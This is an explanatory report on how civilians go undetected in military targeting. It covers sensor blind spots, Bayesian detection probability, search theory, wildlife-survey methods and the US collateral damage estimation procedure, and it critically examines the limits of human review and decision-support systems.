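# Civilians Nobody Detected: Sensor Gaps, Missed People and the Limits of Human Review in Military Targeting

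## What a reviewer sees and how civilians go missing from it

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, with which weapon and when. The law of war requires them to take feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to spare civilians, so the reviewer who approves a strike needs to know who is near the target. Reviewers are rarely within sight of the target. They work from video, photographs, intelligence reports, maps and tables, and increasingly from the output of decision-support systems, which are software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a human to decide on. If none of these sources recorded a civilian, the reviewer doesn't see that person or any sign that someone is missing.

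*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents that CNA, a US research organisation, had analysed, and divides accidental harm into two kinds. In misidentification, forces attack civilians they mistake for fighters. This accounted for about half of the incidents in Afghanistan. In collateral damage, forces attack a valid target and also hurt people nearby. Most of the harm from collateral damage came from things nobody had anticipated, including the presence of people nobody had seen.

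Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, read more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, which Khan, a journalist, had obtained by suing the Department of Defense. They cite a New York Times count from these files, in which a failure to detect civilians played a part in a fifth of the cases. The share was higher at the sites that Times reporters visited, where this failure played a part in 37 percent of the cases the military had accepted as credible and in nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths and injuries. These sites were not a random sample, since reporters needed to find the exact spot and living witnesses.

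The civilians discussed here either did not appear on the screen or appeared as something other than a person, unlike misidentified civilians, who appeared under the wrong label.

### One strike, from observation to approval

In an invented but ordinary case, analysts suspect that an armed group stores rockets in a two-storey house in a town. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses published military doctrine into four phases, and the house passes through all of them. In the first phase, commanders set an aim, here to cut the supply of rockets. In the second, analysts look for targets that serve the aim and a suitable way to attack them. An informant has named the house, intercepted calls point to the same street, and a drone films the building on three afternoons. The analysts use the film to write up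 a pattern of life, a record of who comes and goes.

Software can be used at several of these points. Some systems describe what is in the data, for instance by flagging a vehicle in the video, while others predict what an enemy will do or recommend an action. Dorsey and Bo (2025) studied the reported use of such systems by the Israeli armed forces since October 2023 in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They argue that the systems play a growing part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets.

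Other staff check the address against the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Then comes the collateral damage estimate (CDE), a procedure that predicts harm to civilians and civilian objects, and with it the choice of weapon, aim point and hour. The contents of the final package differ between armed forces, but the reviewer will typically have something like this:

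- an aerial image with an outline around the house, and the coordinates
- some minutes of video, recorded or live
- a written summary of the intelligence, with or without the dates on which somebody collected it
- the pattern of life
- the result of the no-strike check
- the result of the CDE, with the proposed weapon and time

The reviewer approves the attack, aircraft carry it out, and in the last phase staff assess its effect. But the drone filmed only on three afternoons. Nobody filmed at night or covered the yard behind the house, and no item on the list has a place to record those gaps.

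More software can reduce the information in the package a reviewer sees. Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes systems that would detect a target, simulate several ways of attacking it and propose a single plan for a human to approve or reject. He presents this as a theoretical possibility for the most integrated systems. Time pressure also reduces what the package contains. A strike on a house may take weeks to plan, but a strike on a moving vehicle may have to be planned in minutes, and *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) points out that the expected harm around a moving vehicle changes constantly with its position.

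### Counting the misses

Suppose that 50 people are in and around the house. The watchers and their software together report 45 people. Of these reports 40 are correct and 5 are false, say a few sacks, a dog and a water tank that the afternoon sun has warmed. Each false report is a false positive. The 10 people who were present and whom nobody reported are false negatives, or misses. Two ratios describe the result:

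Precision = correct reports ÷ all reports = 40 ÷ 45, about 89 percent.

Recall = correct reports ÷ people present = 40 ÷ 50, or 80 percent.

Recall is the share of the people present who made it into the report. The equivalent for a single person is the detection probability, the chance that someone who is present gets reported. Comparing totals alone can understate how many people were missed. If 50 people were present and the report counted 45, it seems to have missed five, but it missed ten if five of those 45 were false detections.

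A reviewer with enough time could work out precision by checking the 45 reports one at a time and striking out the false ones. Calculating recall also requires knowing that 50 people were present, and nobody on the reviewer's side has that number. If 100 people had been present and the same 45 reports had come in, the reviewer's screen would look the same and precision would still be 89 percent, but recall would fall to 40 percent.

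### Five ways to go missing

A civilian may go undetected because nobody observed the place, or because a roof, trees or darkness hid them. They may also have been in view but missed by the software or the human watcher. Planners may have relied on a population record that wrongly listed nobody there, or one that was once right but had gone out of date.

A sensor observes only a limited area at any moment, called its footprint. A camera that zooms in on a target covers less of the street around it, and drone operators often zoom in just before an attack. Lewis and Ilachinski list undetected people and vehicles moving into the area among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding whether to attack. Observation can also be too brief. According to Hathaway and Khan, the US military in Iraq and Syria often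 concluded from a few seconds of scanning that no civilians were present, and during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa it had too few surveillance drones to film for long before or after strikes.

Where somebody did look, the question becomes what the instrument could register. Each of the common kinds has its own blind spots.

| Sensor | What it registers | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | Reflected light | Roofs, walls, tree cover, cloud, smoke, dust, darkness |
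| Thermal camera | Heat from surfaces | Roofs, walls, window glass, thick cloud; ground about as warm as a human body |
| Airborne radar | Reflected radio waves | Most buildings; dense trees at many wavelengths; people who keep still, for radars that pick out movement; images too coarse to show a person |
| Phone-signal collection | Transmissions from handsets | People without phones, small children above all; phones that are off or out of network; positions too rough to tell one house from the next |

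Thermal cameras work in darkness and radar works through cloud, so armed forces combine them. The combination does very little to reveal a family sitting still in a ground-floor room with the phone off. Such families are not rare in war. Lewis and Ilachinski report confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings in areas of heavy fighting, where forces had believed civilians were gone. In Iraq, the coalition and its partners advised residents to shelter at home, and Hathaway and Khan observe that people who followed the advice were less likely to show up in pre-strike scans. Holland Michel states the general rule that if a type of sensor cannot detect hidden objects, their absence from its data does not prove that they are absent. The more likely a sensor is to detect people who are present, the more an empty image should lower the estimate of how many are there.

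Reviewers can miss people who are visible in the footage. On 12 November 2015, a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, killed a child whom watchers had perceived as "an unknown heavy object" being dragged by an adult. The monitoring group Airwars quotes the military's admission that the mistake became clear when reviewers played the same footage on a 62-inch high-definition television. The sensor had recorded the child, so the error lay in the display or in how watchers interpreted it. People who fixate on a target may also fail to notice somebody walking into the edge of the picture. Software that detects people in images misses some too, and Holland Michel notes that even subtle differences in how data were collected can make a machine-learning system fail.

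The remaining two ways civilians go missing involve no sensor. For people indoors, planners rely on assumptions about how many people are in a given type of building at a given hour. Lewis and Ilachinski object that these estimates rest on a standard statistical model, although war disrupts the routines behind it, and that nobody calibrates the models against the results of strikes. A planner may assume that a workshop district is empty at night. In Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, displaced families who could not afford rent were living around such a district, and the military did not know.

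Data age is the time since somebody last observed or confirmed a piece of information. Errors caused by old data are harder to notice because the record was once correct. In March 2017 the coalition struck a building in Tabqa, Syria, as a weapons factory, relying on intelligence packages that were ten and twenty-eight months old. The packages showed that the building had earlier been a bakery and food distribution centre. Information can also go out of date much faster. A collateral damage estimate (CDE) describes conditions at the time it is made, and Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard process or tool for checking whether anything had changed between the estimate and the attack.

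The five ways call for different remedies. Longer filming helps when a yard went unobserved but not when a roof hides the people inside. A second watcher might have recognised the child in Ramadi but could not have known who slept in Hawija. Software is only one source of misses, because a human watcher or the person who compiles a table can also miss people. The files from Iraq and Syria record many people whom humans overlooked, and the Pentagon began Project Maven, its effort to analyse drone video with AI, only in 2017, late in the period those files cover.

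### Why a miss leaves nothing to check

A flagged item has a position and an image, so the reviewer can enlarge the picture, ask for another pass of the drone or call the analyst who made the entry. If the flag was wrong, the check will probably show it. A missed person has no entry to check. The only way to find that person is to search the whole area again, preferably with a different instrument, and the reviewer has no particular reason to order this for one strike rather than another.

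A human reviewer adds less protection when they miss the same people the machine misses. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) tabulates the possible errors when a human operator and a machine both judge whether a person or object is protected. Either can stop the attack, so protection fails only when both are wrong. If each misses one protected person in five, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only one in twenty-five. But misses are often related. A roof can hide the same person from both, in which case the second judgement adds nothing. The operator may also rely on the machine, because the way a system presents its recommendations can predispose people to accept them, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). An operator who looks only where the machine has flagged something will miss everyone the machine missed, which brings the rate back to one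 in five.

Counting the dead after a strike and comparing the count with the estimate could correct this. In the US files from Iraq and Syria, such counts were seldom made on the ground. Hathaway and Khan found a single incident in which US military officials visited the site to collect evidence. Assessors otherwise relied heavily on video, sometimes a minute or two of it, with smoke over the rubble. They judged about 1,100 allegations "non-credible" and a little over 200 credible, but reporters who visited the sites frequently found that a "non-credible" report had been true.

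The video also affects which deaths the military acknowledges. The military was most likely to identify casualties by itself when people entered the frame after the weapon had left the aircraft. Such people appear in more than half of the cases it deemed credible but make up only 10 percent of the casualties it acknowledged. The camera shows the death of a man who walks into the frame but not the deaths of a family under a roof, so the military can record the strike that killed the family as having harmed nobody and base its next estimate on that record.

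Assessment has become more formal since then, but it is still done from a distance. The US Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen. The unit involved did not interview witnesses or visit the site for any of the three, because the area was contested. The department says that it had a significant amount of reliable information from intelligence, imagery and open sources, but the report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured in the strike near Saada, while its text gives 47 dead and 68 injured. Another 15 incidents in Yemen, reported by non-governmental organisations, were still under assessment.

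Some corrections come years after a strike. On 1 April 2018, a US air strike near El Burr, Somalia, killed a woman and a child, whose deaths the military later acknowledged. In 2025, after civil society groups sent it information, US Africa Command reviewed the footage again using new methods, interviewed more people and concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

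## Probability theory: how much an empty picture proves

Suppose the drone passes over the suspected rocket store once more before the attack, and the footage shows nobody. Civilians may still be there, and probability theory gives the exact chance that they are, given two numbers. The first, p, is the chance that civilians are present, as judged before the drone looked. The second, d, is the detection probability, which here means the chance that the look reveals at least one civilian if any are present.

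Say that p is 0.6 and d is 0.3, both invented. Among 100 houses like this one, 60 have civilians in or around them, and the drone picks somebody up at 18 of the 60. At the other 42 it shows nobody. It also shows nobody at the 40 houses that really are empty. Reviewers therefore receive 82 empty pictures, and 42 of these, or 51 percent, come from houses with civilians. The general form is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

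P(present, given that none were seen) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The part before the division sign is the chance that civilians are there and the drone misses them. The part after it is that same chance plus the chance that nobody is there. The formula assumes that the drone never mistakes a water tank for a person at an empty house, and allowing for such mistakes would raise the answer slightly. In this example, the empty picture lowers the chance of civilians only from 60 percent to 51 percent.

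More looks help if their misses are independent. The chance of missing the civilians on all four looks is then 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Putting that in place of (1 − d) in the formula gives a 0.26 probability that civilians are present. But if everyone is indoors and the camera cannot see through the roof, d is zero and the probability stays at 0.6 however long the drone watches.

### Repeated looks through one sensor

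Most houses lie somewhere between these two cases, because the analyst does not know whether the family is staying in or coming and going. Suppose the two are equally likely. A family that stays in is invisible, and a family that comes and goes has a 0.6 chance of being seen on each look. The average chance is still 0.3, so the first empty picture again leaves a 51 percent chance that civilians are present. After four empty pictures, the chance is 43 percent instead of 26 percent. It stays at about 43 percent however many more empty pictures follow, because the film has by then almost ruled out a family that comes and goes, and more film of the same kind cannot show a family that stays in.

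Repeated observations with one sensor usually share other causes of failure besides a roof that hides people. They are often made from the same angle, at the same hour and by the same person, who may already have decided that the yard is empty. A tenth afternoon of video therefore adds less evidence than a first night of video or a call to someone who lives on the street.

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, went wrong because of a shared cause of this kind. Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders carried an acoustic beacon, and two ships listened for 31 days without hearing either. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they later used that result to make a probability map for the French investigators. They gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and the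 ships a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of hearing at least one. If the impact either spared both or destroyed both, the chance was 0.72. The team settled on a weighted average of the two, 0.77.

The wreck lay in an area where the ships had listened thoroughly for its beacons. The investigators sent the next search, in August 2009, to an area where the ships had not listened. Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed neither had worked, and on this map the wreck lay in a high-probability area. Searchers found it in April 2011, after a week of searching. When investigators recovered one recorder and connected its beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal, and the team concluded that both beacons had probably failed.

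The team treated another failed search more cautiously from the start. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days and found none. In theory, a search of that size should have found something, so the team assigned a probability of 0.7 that it had been ineffective for unknown reasons. An analyst with film of a quiet house could similarly allow for the possibility that everyone is indoors. The size of the allowance would be a judgement, as it was for Stone and colleagues.

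### What search planners measure

The mathematics of searching goes back to B. O. Koopman's work for the US Navy during the Second World War, when it was hunting German submarines. The US Coast Guard adapted his theory to rescue at sea in the 1950s. His central quantity is the sweep width, W. A sensor's sweep width is the width of the strip in which a perfect sensor, one that finds everything inside the strip and nothing outside it, would make the same number of finds. It depends on the sensor, the object and the conditions, so the same camera has a different sweep width for a truck on a road than for a child under trees.

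The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) sets out the rest. Sweep width times the length of the searcher's path, L, is the search effort. Effort divided by the size of the area, A, is the coverage, C. If the path wanders over the area at random, the detection probability is

d = 1 − e^(−C), where C = WL ÷ A

The formula comes from dividing the path into n short pieces. Each piece has a chance of WL ÷ nA of passing close enough to the person, so the chance that every piece misses is (1 − WL ÷ nA)^n, which approaches e^(−C) for large n. At a coverage of 1, the searcher has swept an area equal to the whole district, but the detection probability is only 0.63 because a random path crosses some ground more than once and some not at all. At a coverage of 2, it is 0.86. A perfect sensor on neat parallel tracks would find everything at a coverage of 1. The booklet treats the random curve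 as the least an organised search should achieve, and also as a fair estimate of what real searches achieve once navigation errors, weather and moving people disrupt the plan.

The derivation assumes that the person keeps still, that they are equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and that the sweep width is above zero. For an ordinary camera and a person under a concrete roof, the sweep width is zero, so the coverage is also zero however far the drone flies.

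The booklet also includes a shortcut that would mislead a targeting reviewer. If an area has a 60 percent chance of containing the missing person, and a search with a 75 percent detection probability finds nothing, the planner lowers the 60 percent to 15. Bayes' rule gives 27 percent, because it also divides by the overall probability of finding nothing. Skipping that division doesn't affect a planner's choice of where to search next, since it would scale every area's probability by the same factor. But a reviewer assessing a single house needs the probability itself, which the shortcut nearly halves in this example.

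Rescuers on land long had no measured sweep widths, so Koester, Cooper and colleagues (2004), in *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue*, ran five experiments in four American states. They placed human-sized dummies at random points along a marked course, sent experienced volunteers along it and recorded each dummy as found or missed. The sweep width was 142 metres for a dummy in white and orange in a Virginia forest in winter, and 17 metres for a green one in dense summer forest in Washington State. By the formula above, a searcher who walks ten kilometres through one square kilometre would have a 76 percent chance of finding the first dummy and a 16 percent chance of finding the second. Clothing accounts for part of the gap, since the white and orange dummy had a sweep width of 36 metres in the Washington forest.

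Volunteers with hundreds of searches behind them found about the same share of the dummies as newcomers did. Koester and colleagues advise planners to ask searchers only what they saw and in what conditions, not to estimate their own detection probability. The Mountaineer Area Rescue Group (2012), an American volunteer team, calls such estimates "very subjective and often times unreliable" in its training slides, since searchers are judging their chance of finding something they did not see. The Coast Guard's detection probabilities were also too high until the late 1970s, because it worked mainly from the greatest distance at which a crew could spot an object. Stone and colleagues capped every sensor's detection probability at 0.9 because, in their experience, manufacturers and operators tend to give optimistic figures.

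### How wildlife surveys estimate what they missed

Biologists who count animals from the air also don't know how many are there, and they have developed ways to estimate how many they miss. They separate *availability*, which is whether an observer could have seen the animal when the aircraft passed, from *perception*, which is whether the observer noticed an available animal. *An easily implemented single‐visit survey method*, which concerns terrapins in Florida, gives examples of unavailable animals: those under water, in a burrow or temporarily away. *Improving inference for aerial surveys of bears* divides the process into four probabilities: that the animal's home range overlaps the surveyed area, that the animal is in the area at the time, that it is available, and that the observer detects it. For a resident near the target house, these would be the probabilities of living in the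 district, being at home that afternoon, being outdoors, and being noticed by the watcher. The chance of a record is the product of all four, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

Two observers who work separately can measure perception. Say that two analysts watch the same film of a street. Analyst A finds 30 people, analyst B finds 24, and 18 people are on both lists. Since A found 18 of B's 24, A seems to notice about three-quarters of the people who can be seen. If A's 30 are three-quarters of the total, the total is 40:

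People visible ≈ 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

The two lists together contain 36 different people, so by this estimate both analysts missed about four others.

If there are 20 more people in the rooms along the street, neither analyst can see them, so A still has 30, B still has 24 and the lists still share 18. The estimate stays at 40, although 60 people are now there. The method accounts only for people the analysts could have seen but missed. For this reason, *Drone images afford more detections of marine wildlife than real-time observers*, which compared the two ways of counting dugongs, applies its two-observer formula only to animals that were available for detection.

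Biologists can sometimes estimate the availability of diving animals from other knowledge. *Co-Occurrence and Habitat Use*, on whales, dolphins and tuna in the Mediterranean, calculates it from how long the animals spend at the surface, how long they stay under and how long a given spot remains in the observer's view. The equivalent for a town would be the share of the day that residents spend outdoors. Peacetime surveys of daily life might supply that figure, but people sheltering from air strikes do not follow their peacetime routines.

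Even for people in the open, the estimate is reliable only if its assumptions hold, including that the analysts work independently. If B copies 24 entries from A's list of 30, the formula gives 30 people visible, and nobody seems to be missing. The same would happen if B were a software detector that also missed people and A could see its marks while watching.

The people also need to be about equally easy to spot. Suppose that 20 of the 40 are in the road, where each analyst notices nine in ten, and 20 are in the shade, where each notices three in ten. Each analyst then finds about 24 people, and the lists share about 18. The formula gives a total of 32 instead of 40, which implies that both analysts missed two people when they actually missed ten. *Effects of distance on detectability of Arctic waterfowl using double‐observer sampling* describes this downward bias as well known, although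 correcting for distance hardly changed the totals in its own helicopter survey.

### Detection rates in the field

Schlossberg, Chase and Griffin (2016), in *Testing the Accuracy of Aerial Surveys for Large Mammals*, tried the two-observer method on elephants in Botswana. On each side of a light aircraft, two observers sat one behind the other, separated by a cloth and using separate intercoms, and counted the same 200-metre-wide strip of ground from a height of about 90 metres. Conditions were good because it was the dry season and the trees were bare. On average, an observer detected 76 percent of the herds and 87 percent of the individual elephants. Observers had a 65 percent chance of noticing a lone elephant and almost never missed herds of more than 25. Detection was worst where trees or shrubs covered the animals. An observer with five hours of training did as well as two with about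 a thousand hours each, but the researchers hesitate to conclude that experience is unimportant, since other surveys have found differences between observers.

The estimated number of herds that both observers missed depended heavily on the model. With data from the same flights, the standard model gave about 22, while a model that allowed for the likelihood that missed herds are smaller than observed ones gave nine.

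Results for other animals are no better. Schlossberg and colleagues cite earlier work by Caughley, in which observers detected 61 percent of large mammals, and suggest that 87 percent may be close to the upper limit for land animals. Observers can also miscount a group they have noticed. In *Errors in aerial survey count data* (2022), Davis, Silverman and colleagues showed 78 people photographs of bird flocks of known size for ten seconds each. The participants ranged from expert aerial observers to biologists who had never flown a survey. They typically counted too few birds, and their errors grew with flock size.

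None of these percentages transfers directly to people on a drone feed. A person is far smaller than an elephant, but a drone can circle for hours, while a survey aircraft passes once. The studies do show that trained observers miss many large animals in the open, even when they know they are being checked.

### Values for a city at war

The formula at the start of this section is beyond dispute, but choosing values for its inputs is difficult. The table gives the chance that civilians are present after one empty picture, for three values of each input.

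| Chance of presence before the look (p) | d = 0 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 23% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 51% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 86% | 47% |

The same empty picture is compatible with anything from a 4 to a 90 percent probability that civilians are present, so a planner who is free to choose p and d can in effect choose the result. How low that probability must be before an attack may go ahead is a legal question.

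Theorists can allow for uncertainty about the inputs. *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* treats the sensor's ability as fixed but unknown, so a search that finds nothing counts partly as evidence that the sensor is poor. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) separates the chance of success that a planner calculates from the search's actual chance of success. But someone must still start with assumptions about how good the sensor might be and where the target might be, and a mistake in those assumptions carries through the calculation.

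Koester and colleagues could measure d because they had placed the dummies themselves and knew where each one was. Nobody knows this about the families in a besieged district. A test on a military range would give a detection probability for that range, but Schlossberg and colleagues doubt that a correction from one elephant survey can be applied even to another elephant survey. Past strikes could perhaps be used to estimate p if somebody had counted who was in the buildings, but the American files from Iraq and Syria rarely include such a count.

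During fighting, some residents leave, which lowers p, and many of those who remain stay indoors, which lowers d. Both changes leave fewer people on the street, so film of it does not show how much each contributed.

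## Doctrine: how the US military estimates civilian casualties before a strike

Film rarely shows how many people are indoors, so planners have to estimate the number. In the US armed forces, trained analysts do this by a standard procedure, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), numbered CJCSI 3160.01B. The Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior officers, issued it for official use only, but the Pentagon has since released it. The 2009 edition is also public. At least one newer version exists, CJCSI 3160.01C, which the trade newspaper Defense Daily describes as classified. Its rules may differ from those described here.

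An instruction of this kind is good evidence of what analysts are supposed to do and which people they can count using the method. Investigators would need to determine how closely a particular staff followed it.

### Five levels

For each bomb, missile and shell, weapons experts first work out a collateral effects radius, the distance from the explosion beyond which the risk to civilians is below a fixed limit. The radius allows for weapons that miss their aim point and for errors in the target's coordinates, and the experts round it up. An analyst measures it from the aim point or from the outline of the target, and the area inside is the collateral hazard area. The analyst then searches this area for collateral objects, meaning civilian buildings, vehicles and other things that do not support the enemy's fighting capability.

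If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally ends. If there is one, the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level, which allows a narrower choice of weapons and usually has a smaller radius.

| Level | Weapon | Danger that determines the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon in the US arsenal, with a few exceptions | Fragments hitting a person in the open |
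| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon of a given class (single warhead or cluster) | Fragments hitting a person in the open |
| 3 | One chosen warhead and fuze, guided or unguided | Fragments, or debris from a buried bomb, hitting a person in the open |
| 4 | One chosen warhead, normally exploding underground or inside the target | Blast damaging nearby buildings |
| 5 | The weapon chosen earlier | The analyst now estimates casualties, using the level 3 or level 4 radius |

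At levels 1 to 3, the limit is a 10 percent chance of a serious wound for someone standing on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. If 50 people stood just outside such a radius, the limit would permit an average of almost five serious wounds, although the allowances in the radius should make the actual number smaller. At level 4, the limit is 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that collapsing structures and flying debris cause most of the harm to people indoors. They also say that nobody has characterised the debris that blast throws up, although troops have seen it endanger civilians.

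Suppose the nearest neighbour of the suspected rocket store lives 30 metres away (all distances in this example are invented). At level 1 the radius is several hundred metres and takes in whole streets, so the result is high. At level 3 the radius is 100 metres, which still includes the neighbour. At level 4 the planners choose a guided bomb that explodes inside the store, where the walls stop most of its fragments. The radius falls to 25 metres, which excludes the neighbour's house, so the result is "CDE 4 Low". The analyst never had to work out a figure for the people 30 metres away, so the reviewer doesn't receive one.

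A "low" result at levels 1 to 4 therefore means that analysts identified no collateral object in the hazard area. They have to check the no-strike list and also search the available imagery for objects missing from it. But at these levels the method accounts for people mainly by identifying the places they occupy, so a family living in a shed that nobody recognises as a home doesn't affect the result.

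The casualty estimate for people inside the target depends on how analysts classify the building. The Joint Chiefs call a building with both military and civilian functions dual-use. For these buildings, analysts must go to level 5 and treat everyone inside as a civilian, unless intelligence supports a more specific description. A family living above the rockets would make the house dual-use. If analysts believe the family has left, they classify the house as having only a military function, and the casualty worksheet has no line for anyone inside except known human shields.

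Level 5 is also required when an outdoor gathering place, such as a park or cemetery, is inside the level 3 hazard area, or when a strike could release chemicals or cause flooding that planners cannot prevent by changing the weapon or aim point.

### The casualty formula

Only at level 5 do analysts estimate a number of people. They take each affected building or outdoor place in turn and calculate:

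Casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors times the fraction of the building inside the radius, which the analyst estimates to the nearest 5 percent. Population density is the assumed number of people per 1,000 square feet for that type of building.

The casualty factor is the share of those people whom the explosion is likely to kill or injure. For a building, the analyst divides the hazard area into an inner circle, with half the radius, and an outer ring. The factor is 1.0 if any part of the building is in the inner circle and 0.25 if only the outer ring reaches it. It is always 1.0 for dual-use targets and people outdoors.

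Suppose that a block of flats near the target measures 60 by 40 feet and has three floors, so its total floor area is 7,200 square feet. Half of it is inside the radius, which leaves 3,600. At an invented density of 5 people per 1,000 square feet and a factor of 1.0, the estimate is

3.6 × 5 × 1.0 = 18 casualties.

If displaced relatives have moved in and tripled the number of occupants, the true density is 15 and the estimate should be 54. An analyst who uses the table will still get 18, because every other term in the formula describes the building or the bomb. With a factor of 0.25, the two figures would be 5 and 14 after rounding up, so the choice of weapon and aim point can change the estimate more than the displaced relatives do.

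The analyst adds up the figures for all affected places, then adds any human shields and any casualties that specialists predict from chemicals or flooding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count only shields who are there against their will, who do not realise their situation, or whose status is unknown. They exclude voluntary shields because they regard them as taking part in hostilities.

The rules for each operation set a non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV), and the analyst then compares the total with it. If the estimate is no higher than the NCV, the result is "CDE 5 Low". If it is higher, the result is "CDE 5 High", and the strike needs approval from the secretary of defense or the president unless they have delegated that power. With an NCV of 20, an estimate of 18 for the block of flats would be low and an estimate of 54 would be high, so leaving out the relatives would change who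 has to approve the strike.

### Choosing the hour

Analysts estimate casualties for day, for night and for special events such as a religious holiday. If any of the three estimates is at or below the NCV, the result is low, provided that the attack happens at that time. The analyst then adds a restriction such as "Night attack only".

This rule can move an attack to the most dangerous hour if the table is wrong. If the block is a workshop, listed at 5 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.2 by night, and the NCV is 10, the day estimate of 18 is above the NCV. The night estimate is 0.72, which the analyst rounds up to 1, so the form restricts the attack to night. But if displaced families sleep between the machines at 15 people per 1,000 square feet, the expected number of casualties at night is 54. A table for workshops could not have revealed the displaced families in Hawija at any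 hour.

### The population density tables

The blank population density table in the 2015 instruction has about thirty rows, one for each type of place. Housing has four rows, which distinguish towns from villages and richer households from poorer ones. Other rows cover schools, hospitals, shops, restaurants, offices, factories, railway stations, warehouses, theatres, stadiums and parks. There is no row for a school or factory where displaced people are living.

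The two public versions differ on who fills in the table. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff required the regional commands to develop the population data themselves and keep it current, though they could ask the intelligence agencies for help. By 2015 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, was producing the tables with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and imagery for the military. The commands told the laboratory which countries they needed first and remained responsible for the tables in their region. They could use several tables for one country where crowding varied between districts.

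The instruction does not explain how the laboratory arrives at its figures. Oak Ridge researchers have described the work elsewhere as estimating how many people occupy each type of building under normal patterns of life, largely from public information. The Joint Chiefs define the densities in similar terms, as "socialized cultural norms" for each activity. They also state that the figures rest on standard maximum densities, so in peacetime a table may well overstate the number of people in an average building. Whether that margin is enough for a city full of displaced people depends on how many have moved and where.

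Analysts should replace the table's figure for a particular building if a commander on the ground or pattern-of-life surveillance provides a better one, as long as someone keeps the information current. An analyst who knows about a shelter can then count the people in it. An analyst can also choose a lower figure because footage shows little activity at a house, which makes the estimate less accurate if the residents are staying indoors.

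### People and dangers outside the estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several things that the method does not account for, including unknown transient civilians such as people walking down the street or passing in cars. However, planners should look for predictable gatherings, such as rush-hour traffic or the crowd at a football match, and include them at level 5.

Level 4 also assumes that civilians are inside buildings, whose walls offer some protection from fragments. The reasoning is that nobody can predict where passers-by will be, so planners can protect only what can be "seen, sensed, or known with collection assets". A child playing in the yard 30 metres from the rocket store is therefore left out of the calculation, even if the adults indoors are as safe as assumed.

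Analysts must also include every structure in the estimate except those that are clearly uninhabitable, such as animal pens, buildings with no roof and "dilapidated shacks". A trained imagery analyst should make this judgement if time permits. These examples make sense in a peaceful farming district, but after months of shelling, a roofless house that looks like a ruin from the air may be a family's only shelter.

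The estimate includes tents that analysts see. If nobody has established a pattern of life, the analyst uses the population density for a poor household in a village or the countryside. Suppose that density is 6 people per 1,000 square feet. The formula then assigns 1.2 people to a 200-square-foot tent that houses a family of six. For a hundred such tents, it would miss 480 people.

For a rocket store, the most serious omission may be secondary explosions. The Joint Chiefs exclude them because nobody can consistently measure or predict what happens when a weapons cache or fuel tank blows up. They advise commanders to consider the extra risk, but the radius on the form still accounts only for the bomb. The method also excludes weapon malfunctions and unforeseen delivery errors.

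Many attacks do not need a formal estimate. The procedure is not required for tank cannon, machine guns, or the guns and small rockets of aircraft up to a calibre of 105 millimetres, because the danger from these weapons depends more on where the rounds land than on the size of the explosion. The law of war still applies to them. When time is short, an aircrew or forward observer can make what the Joint Chiefs call a field estimate, usually by voice and usually without the level 4 analysis. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a "degraded mode" with a greater risk of error. They also state that the procedure should not be the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target and does not limit the right of self-defence.

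The estimate can also omit civilians who are mistaken for fighters. According to a footnote in the instruction, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. The analyst who prepares the estimate must confirm that someone has identified the target, but does not make the identification. If everyone believes that farmers loading a truck are fighters, the analyst can complete every step correctly and still not count them as civilians.

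### What the commander must hear

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimates "perishable" and tell commanders and analysts not to mistake them for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They write that nobody can predict precisely who will be in an area, so a level 5 result must never be treated as an exact count of casualties.

They also require someone to tell the commander, aloud or on the image showing the estimate, about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind it. This rule covers the techniques for reducing harm, such as burying the bomb or changing the aim point, and the quality of the information supporting them. Analysts must also note their assumptions about nearby buildings. The rules do not specifically mention the density figure or the hours when nobody was watching, though a careful officer could read them as covering both. The standard result has space for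 the level, the weapon, any restrictions and the estimate, but not for a range or an indication of how reliable the estimate is.

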